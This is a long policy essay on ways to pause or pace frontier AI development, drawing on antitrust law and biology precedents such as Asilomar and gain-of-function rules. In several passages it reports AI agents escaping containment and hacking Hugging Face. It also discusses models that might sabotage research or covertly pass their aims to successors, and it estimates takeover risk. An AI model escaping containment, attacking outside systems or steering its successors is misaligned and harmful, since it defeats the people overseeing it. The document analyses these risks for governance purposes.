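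Nobody has shown that a model on sale meets the second definition. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, and taking over a company's computers falls far short of disempowering humanity. No evaluator can directly test whether a model meets the definition, so the agency would have to infer it from tests of separate skills, such as hacking and deception, and then persuade a court that those skills together were sufficient. The word "undermining" makes this harder, because a model that could disrupt a few federal agencies might qualify.

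Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed humans across *most* domains or tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Requiring all three makes the definition less likely to cover an ordinary product. Less also depends on the definition, because the bill requires testing rather than banning superintelligence. Developers must take part in a government testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day, and the programme must assess whether superintelligence is getting close.

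Sanders and Casar could exempt current products by changing "match or exceed" to "far exceed" and "a broad range" to "nearly all". But developers could then build a model good enough to automate AI research, and that model might produce a superintelligent successor. Barnett wants to restrain these weaker models for that reason. Biologists have had similar trouble deciding which experiments count as gain-of-function research.

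Any definition based on ability also can't be applied until a model exists, because evaluators have to test it. Barnett points out that the weights (parameters) of the best freely available models take up about a terabyte, which is easy to copy, so a government could never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a forbidden model. A capability definition helps state what a law is trying to prevent, but the law also needs a limit that applies before training if it is to stop developers in time.

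### Restrictions on research

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research, because algorithms could keep improving under a limit on compute alone. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. Another invention like that could make a compute limit obsolete with little warning. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

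The draft covers four kinds of work: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered sites that would escape monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international division would class each activity as either controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work, so a university lecture on a faster training algorithm could be a violation.

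Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. That boundary will be hard to police. A technique that makes a model better at chemistry often works on other subjects too, and a safety researcher who finds out why a model makes mistakes has also learned how to improve it. The draft is also not entirely settled on methods that get more out of an existing model. Its commentary would prohibit better algorithms for running models, but its definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting.

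American law contains precedents for controlling knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would raise the same question about free speech, and it would affect a much larger commercial field. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend restrictions on AI research as the only way to make a long halt work. Based on the numbers in the table, that seems right for a halt of decades, though a pause of a year or so could probably work without them.

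Officials would enforce such a ban by monitoring the people able to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to it, few enough for officials to keep in touch with. Monitoring them achieves much less if AI can do the research.

### Limits on AI that does AI research

Several proposals from 2026 would therefore regulate how companies use AI inside their own laboratories. The most specific come from the AI Futures Project. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose two rules for American companies and recommend that the US government adopt one of them.

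The first would require a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety, the company would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of the code. If it used that compute to improve its products instead, its competitors would benefit from work it had paid for. This is a clever but partial answer to the overlap between safety and capability research. Lifland and colleagues assume that the safety work would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. They also worry that companies would keep their best algorithms out of the experiments for fear of leaking them, which would make the research less useful. They suggest starting with a share of about 5% and raising it if the rule works.

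The second is a waiting period, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. (Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.) The public would usually get a model before it started improving its successors. The wait would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its aims. The rule would hinder companies little if AI did not speed up research very much, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to oppose it. If they are wrong, the rule would slow progress most when progress is fastest.

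Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. Designing a new training algorithm does and fixing a bug in a payment system doesn't, but much of an AI company's software serves both products and research. Exemptions for safety work would make the rule less harmful but also easier to evade.

The Institute for Progress finds the term "pacing" too vague and proposes a conditional restriction instead. Government experts would first identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. Ordinary innovation would not be restricted, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today. However, the thresholds have not yet been specified, so the proposal does not yet define exactly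 what would be restricted.

### Compute caps or safety cases

Lifland and colleagues consider all of these rules crude and would ideally regulate risk itself. A company would make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its work is safe enough to continue. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk over a coming period, and the government would set the maximum risk allowed.

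Their example limits each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover to about 1% a month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would together run a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. They admit that this is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that per hour. They chose 1% because they think an American company could meet it without falling behind China.

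People who think AI development should slow down disagree over this design because they differ in how far they trust the assessors. Those who trust them can point out that a compute share slows safe and dangerous work equally, and gains most of its extra time early on, when models are less capable and the time is worth less. A ceiling on risk would reward a company for choosing a safer algorithm, even one ten times less efficient. It would also give a company a reason to withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, and withdrawing it would do more good than training the next one slowly.

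Supporters of compute rules reply that an auditor can measure 70% of a company's compute, but nobody can check a judgement that the risk is 1% a month. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use a supposedly high risk to punish a company it disliked without anyone being able to prove bias. Few people have the skills to estimate these risks, either. Lifland and colleagues note that METR's report on risks at the leading companies contains no numerical estimates. They would start with a simple rule and move to safety cases once assessors had practice, which seems sensible, although governments tend to keep the rules they have.

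Prohibitionists have a more basic objection. If regulators don't understand alignment either, as Scher and colleagues argue, an honest assessor would reject every safety case for superintelligence, making the rule a ban in effect, while a lenient assessor would license systems that nobody understands.

The effect of a testing rule also depends on what happens when the assessor is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test models before release. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed regulator would then approve models by default. Under a true safety-case rule, the developer would have to wait, which gives companies a reason to want the regulator properly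 funded.

### Banning a purpose

Treaty drafters can also define what is forbidden by its purpose. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues use as a precedent, forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It doesn't ban lasers, which armies and hospitals both need, and it sets no limit on their power that better engineering could make irrelevant. The biological weapons treaty treats germs in much the same way.

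Applied to AI, a ban based on purpose would forbid anyone to develop a model in order to create superintelligence. It would not need a FLOP limit, and it would cover methods nobody has invented yet. But companies rarely have to state their purpose, and a laboratory could describe almost any general-purpose model as a tool for medicine or programming. Accidents are a worse problem. Nobody builds a blinding laser by mistake, but a company that only wanted a better programming assistant might train a model far more capable than it expected, and the ban would not cover it.

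Scher and colleagues deal with this by combining purpose with numerical limits. Countries would promise not to seek superintelligence, and the treaty would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation was trying to build it. An inspector would then have to prove only how much compute a developer had used, not its intent. The technical body could also permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The presumption would be harsh on a company that miscounted its compute, because the treaty would treat the error as an attempt to build superintelligence.

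## How biologists and their funders have halted dangerous research

Biologists have debated for fifty years which experiments to forbid, and several times they have paused work during the debate. In 1974 and 2012 they agreed among themselves to pause. Since 2014 the American government has twice stopped funding certain experiments. Scientists have also called on one another not to build "mirror" bacteria or edit the genes of future children, though one scientist has already done such editing.

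### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to splice genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in the later 1970s, describes what followed in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

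By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier, and worried scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into it. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter in which it asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside cells. The committee also asked researchers to think hard before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop.

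Nobody could enforce the moratorium, yet Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed it. Compliance was easier because the field was small, most of its leaders knew one another, and NIH paid for much of the work, including some in Europe. The letter also promised a meeting early the next year, so nobody had to give up an experiment for long.

About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They did not know how dangerous the experiments they had stopped were, and they could not find out without doing them. They were able to restart by matching precautions to the suspected risk. Riskier work needed more secure laboratories, and researchers would use weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside them. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what courts and regulators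 might do if the scientists failed to agree, which pushed them towards agreement. The next morning the conference voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over", though some experiments remained off limits. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to write the 1974 letter and now wanted to drop the restrictions.

The halt had lasted seven months. The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, so a scientist who ignored it risked losing a grant. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The first substantial relaxation came at the end of 1978. Compliance was good, but in 1977 a San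 Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified.

### Restraint, or a narrow debate?

Asilomar's admirers see it as an example of a profession accepting limits on its own work before anyone had been hurt. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) concede in *Self-Regulation of Science* that more recent laboratory accidents make self-regulation look hopeless, but they argue from the history of the first NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves.

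Critics of the Asilomar conference question its guest list and its agenda. Berg chose the final list of participants. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. People outside science were already arguing about "human genetic engineering", as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* documents, but the organisers kept to laboratory safety. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat. His absence was a serious gap because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. Alexander Capron, one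 of the lawyers at the conference, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about doing the work.

Benjamin Hurlbut argues in a 2025 *Science* essay, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that the real legacy of the 1975 Asilomar conference is the idea that scientists should govern themselves and the public should trust them to do it. Many of the original leaders came close to conceding part of this when they met again 25 years later. One of the four non-scientists who attended in 1975 recalled in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that these leaders agreed the conference had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately narrowed the questions.

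Both sides are describing the same trade-off. A hundred and fifty people were able to agree in three and a half days on how to do the experiments safely because they did not ask whether to do them, or who should decide. People outside the meeting then raised those questions. On the day NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, and Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations before scientists and the public made peace. The White House Accord has the same limitation, since it covers how six companies should control their frontier models but not whether they should build them.

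### Bird flu and the American funding pauses

In 2011 two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. An American advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details, but later changed its mind. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days.

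The pause lasted a year, to give scientists and governments time to discuss the risks. The researchers ended it themselves in January 2013. New American rules followed the next month, Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. No signatory is known to have broken the promise, but it bound only people who had signed. The journals published both papers in full during the pause, so others could still learn how to do the experiments.

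In October 2014, after a series of accidents with anthrax and flu in government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread in mammals. (SARS and MERS are deadly relatives of the virus that causes COVID-19.) The government could enforce the halt because it controlled the grants, but a laboratory with private or foreign money could have carried on. The halt initially applied to 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. It ended after three years, in December 2017, when officials started reviewing risky projects one at a time. That review examined only a handful of projects in its first years, because the agencies that wanted to fund the research also decided which proposals to send for review.

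The White House wrote broader rules in 2024, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that they were narrower than a 2023 draft. Universities had prepared to apply them from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace them and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

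The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that funders suspended 40 projects in the meantime, about half of them on tuberculosis. Those projects stay suspended until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up a review board, which the policy gives them until January 2027 to do. Bostrom has a much larger fear, that a brief AI moratorium might never end, but that could begin in the same way, if the temporary pause needs no renewal and the policy meant to replace it keeps being delayed.

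The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that might turn out to be dangerous goes to the independent board, which should answer within 90 days. Scientists must declare in writing whether the policy affects their proposals, and the board can audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal is unaffected. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Private research remains legal, and the government acknowledges that stopping it would take an act of Congress.

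### Why gain-of-function research is hard to define

Taken literally, the term "gain of function" covers much of modern biology. A bacterium engineered to make human insulin has gained a function, and so has a flu virus that a vaccine maker has adapted to grow in eggs. Regulators want to stop only the experiments that could start an outbreak, and they have alternated between defining those experiments by a list of pathogens and by a description of outcomes.

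A list of pathogens makes a rule easy to apply. The 2014 pause covered only work on influenza, SARS and MERS, so scientists who studied anything else could ignore it. But it also covered useful research, such as adapting MERS to mice to test treatments, and microbes that aren't on the list can become dangerous too.

A rule based on outcomes covers every microbe, but somebody has to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. In 2016 NIH had to decide whether the pause covered an American nonprofit's work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which involved fitting parts of newly found bat coronaviruses onto a known one. Officials ruled that it did not, because similar hybrids had turned out weaker than the original. One of the new hybrids then made mice sicker than the original virus did. Politicians and scientists were still arguing years later over whether this had been gain-of-function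 research, and each side could point to a definition that supported it. (These viruses were only distant relatives of the one that causes COVID-19.)

The 2026 policy relies on outcomes. It bans experiments that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of any of seven results, if serious harm to society could follow:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it, or a vaccine against it
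- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Tuberculosis research shows how hard it can be to decide whether an experiment is banned. Researchers routinely grow bacteria that resist a new drug to learn how the drug will fail, which formally matches the third result on the list. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so a resistant strain in a laboratory is unlikely to cause a disaster. Whether the experiment is banned depends on what counts as serious harm, which the policy defines broadly enough to include a surge in hospital admissions or a loss of agricultural trade. According to a footnote, scientists should also weigh the possible medical benefits.

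When the order appeared, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) promised that it would discourage "subjective interpretation" of the rules, but the resulting policy needs interpretation at almost every step. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, thinks the policy could prove anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology is more hostile, and says that shutting down such broad categories of research would hurt the country's response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

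Legislators regulating AI face much the same choice. Developers can check a limit in FLOP beforehand, but like a list of pathogens, it goes out of date. A rule against "dangerous capabilities" is harder to check beforehand, as the seven outcomes are. In more than a decade and at least four sets of American rules, biologists have not found wording that avoids both problems.

### Refusing to build mirror life

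Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from one form and its proteins from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, many antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise molecules by their shape, so they might do little to stop a mirror bacterium, which could spread through people, crops and wildlife.

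In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the dangers of mirror life in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had worked towards creating it before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The scientists and others now ask that nobody create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would be safe. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a similar condition for superintelligence, but also requires public support.

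The refusal seems to be holding. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Two American philanthropies have said they will not fund this work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to ECOticias. The 2026 American policy lists the creation of mirror organisms among its banned outcomes. But refusing is still easy, because experts think building a mirror organism would take another 10 to 30 years. No government had outlawed building one by September 2026.

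Scientists agree less about whether to restrict the steps leading to a mirror cell. Cells make proteins with a large molecular machine called a ribosome. A mirror ribosome could make useful drugs, since mirror proteins last longer in the body, but it would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Some scientists would ban mirror ribosomes, while others would allow them on condition that nobody puts one into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, argues against setting the limit just short of disaster, because a small violation would then be enough to cause it. One proposal would let companies sell short pieces of mirror DNA but nothing close to a full genome, a limit they could check before filling an order. The biochemist David Perrin questions the danger itself, saying that mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and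 that several common antibiotics should still work.

Writing for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that governments cannot wait for a warning, because the first successful experiment might be impossible to contain. They want the United States to work openly with Chinese scientists and to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it. Less than two weeks before they published, the US government adopted a policy that cuts off federal money for biological research in China and other "countries of concern". The policy may protect American secrets, but it also removes some of the contacts through which Americans would learn what Chinese laboratories were doing.

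### Edited children

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it practical in the 2010s to edit human embryos. The resulting children can pass such changes on to their own children. *Trust in Science*, a paper from 2017, found that scientists had responded much as they had in the 1970s, by talking among themselves, publishing a call for a ban on certain uses, and then holding a conference. The conference, in Washington in December 2015, concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and there was broad agreement in society.

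In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. A third child followed. Scientists had no means of punishing him, but a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

In March 2019, 18 scientists, including Berg, called on governments to commit to a moratorium on heritable genome editing for a fixed period, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments have not agreed to one globally, though a survey published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited the practice. In 2025, gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium, while a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million from private investors to study embryo editing.

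Almost everyone has kept to the ban on editing embryos. One person broke it, and the ban survived because the breach affected only three children. A single mirror bacterium could be a disaster for everybody, and prohibitionists believe the same of a single superintelligence. If they are right, a halt on AI needs far better compliance than the embryo-editing ban has had.

### The Pandemic Agreement

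The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. In March 2021, leaders from every region responded to the pandemic by calling for a treaty that would bind countries to prepare for pandemics together, according to The Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026). The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without the United States, which was leaving the organisation.

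Countries that join must plan for outbreaks, watch for new diseases, strengthen their health systems and help spread the production of vaccines and medicines more widely. They must also manage the risk of laboratory accidents. The agreement forbids no research, so a government could ratify it and keep funding every kind of experiment on the American list.

It is not in force either. Countries cannot sign it until they have finished an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, under which they would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines and drugs. Poorer countries do not want to hand over samples and then wait behind richer ones, as many did for COVID-19 vaccines. Negotiators missed their deadline in May 2026. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in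 September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Two weeks of talks in November brought considerable progress on both access and benefits, the Brazilian co-chair said in News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that they now aim to put the annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

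The COVID-19 pandemic led to an agreement about coping with the next one, but not to any that restricts the research some people blame for it. This is discouraging for those who expect an AI disaster to make governments agree on a halt, even though warnings have not. One reason is that nobody has settled whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, and governments are unlikely to ban an activity worldwide while they disagree about whether it caused the pandemic. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could at least read what OpenAI's agents had written to one another. After a much worse AI accident, a treaty might depend on such records surviving and on companies handing them over.

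### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Halt | Who could punish a violation | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nobody | 7 months | Vote at Asilomar, then NIH rules |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | Nobody | 1 year | Researchers resumed after discussion |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Federal funders | 3 years 2 months | Review of each project |
| US suspension, 2025 | Federal funders | No fixed end | Ends when the new review system is ready |
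| Mirror life, 2024 | Funders, through grants | No fixed end | Would end if research showed it was safe |
| Edited children, 2015 | Courts, in many countries | No fixed end | Continues despite one known violator |

The two halts that relied on promises alone were also short, and the people who made those promises knew they would soon be back at work. Academic biologists also had little to gain from secretly breaking the 1974 moratorium, because scientists build careers by publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach. Even He Jiankui wanted credit for his work. An AI company, by contrast, can use a forbidden model internally and profit from the work without publishing anything.

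Government funders have less power over AI than they had over biology. NIH could quickly turn a conference statement into rules because the laboratories needed its grants. The leading AI companies pay for their research from sales and investment, so a government that stopped funding frontier AI would barely slow them. Biology has also been moving toward private funding. Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated the enzyme that set off the 1970s dispute, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech a year after Asilomar, and the 2026 policy still cannot forbid a privately funded experiment.

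Berg's committee could also describe what it wanted to stop in a couple of sentences, and scientists who read them knew which experiments to postpone and which to continue. Oehm says the mirror-life debate is easier than most because mirror molecules, which are useful, are separate from mirror bacteria, which are dangerous. AI developers can't separate useful from dangerous capabilities in this way, because a single training run can improve a model's chemistry, programming and hacking together. A ban on AI research that resembled the Berg letter would have to name particular activities, such as letting a model design its successor, and allow the rest.

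In some respects, though, AI should be easier to halt. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they need buildings full of chips, whereas thousands of laboratories can alter a virus with equipment that fits in a room. The scientists at Asilomar had to trust their colleagues because they could not have monitored their work.

The biologists at Asilomar did have a plan for resuming their research, using secure laboratories and weakened bacteria. The closest equivalent for AI is to keep a model cut off from the internet while testing it. OpenAI was trying to do this in July 2026 when its agents got out. A pause on AI modelled on Asilomar would therefore have to last until somebody built containment that worked, and the companies could not know in advance whether that would take seven months or many years.

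## When one company or one country stops alone

A company can slow down without a treaty, a law or anyone's permission, but the time this gains depends on its lead. Suppose the leading company stops when it is three months ahead and its nearest rival continues at the usual speed. The rival catches up after three months and can then go on to build a more dangerous model. However long the leader waits, it has delayed that model by three months at most. A country that stops alone has the same problem, though its lead may be longer and the countries behind it may depend on it for their own progress.

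### What Anthropic's steps gain

In September Anthropic promised to take in embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did, and it has since started working with them. Amodei says their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. This doesn't delay development, but it makes the company's other promises easier to believe. A company can more easily suppress warnings from its own staff than from these evaluators. Basu notes that in late September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

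Both steps Anthropic announced in November involve a delay. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. Lotz reports that this wait is an experiment. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

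The AI Futures Project has estimated what such measures gain, using its own model of AI progress. Lifland gives these medians:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones |
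| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These delays are estimates from a model, with wide ranges, and nobody has observed any of them. The legal-wait figures also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Lifland thinks the pretraining-delay figure is slightly too low.

A six-week delay to a training run sets Anthropic back by only a few days, because its researchers keep working in the meantime and the run starts with better methods. A waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays can add up.

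Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Anthropic may be giving up a large part of its lead while the world gains less than a week. This would be a terrible trade if the only purpose were to gain time, but better security for the weights may justify the six weeks by itself. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

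Amodei hopes that competitors will copy steps like these, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. This is plausible for embedded evaluators, which are a small burden on a company, but less so for delays, because a rival that also delays falls behind any company that does not. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety from the front of the field encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

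Investors may also limit how long Anthropic can wait. Its shares began trading less than two weeks before the November essay. The prospectus warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but also described how the company could reach a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

### Why companies may not be allowed to slow down together

Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It has also said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to deliberate. Felstead quotes both statements in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) and explains why Anthropic's lawyers might still advise against a deal.

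Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, as is common. In a strict one, each company would keep building even if it knew that the others had stopped. But if Anthropic means what it says, it only needs proof that the others have stopped, which is an easier problem to solve. It would still need a legal way to make the agreement.

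Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement against the harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that no justification can make them legal. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell better products.

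How much legal risk a pause carries depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out four versions in *Coordinated Pausing*, all of which stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead's analysis of the law suggests the following:

- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
- If companies promise one another to pause under stated conditions, a court could find the agreement illegal *per se*.
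- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If a statute requires the pause, most of the problem disappears, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

Firm commitments, duties to notify one another, inspections and penalties would make a private pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Companies cannot count on safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. Even so, a company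 would risk years in court and triple damages.

This uncertainty discourages even much milder forms of cooperation. According to Just Security, employees of some leading developers say that in-house lawyers' worries about competition law are a central reason companies don't work together more on security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks there is more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. That may well be right for sharing test results, but it is less reassuring for companies that want to agree on how fast to improve their products.

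### How rivals and Washington responded

On 12 September, the day Amodei's first essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow government waiver for some of their conversations. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and on 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

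Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. Their evidence consists of public statements and press reports (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew his proposal was risky. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, only to companies doing so jointly, which they say lowers the value of a paid subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*).

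Praising an essay is weak evidence of a deal, and American courts generally require more than proof that competitors acted alike. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the companies, though a lot depends on what they were working on. The plaintiffs also cite the July "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which more than 1,000 employees mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers were asking the government to act, so the letter is odd evidence of a private conspiracy.

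The White House was no more encouraging. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters the day after the essay (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". When companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together, the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, or "moat-digging" in the words of Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Outside the government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also rejected the companies' case for an exemption.

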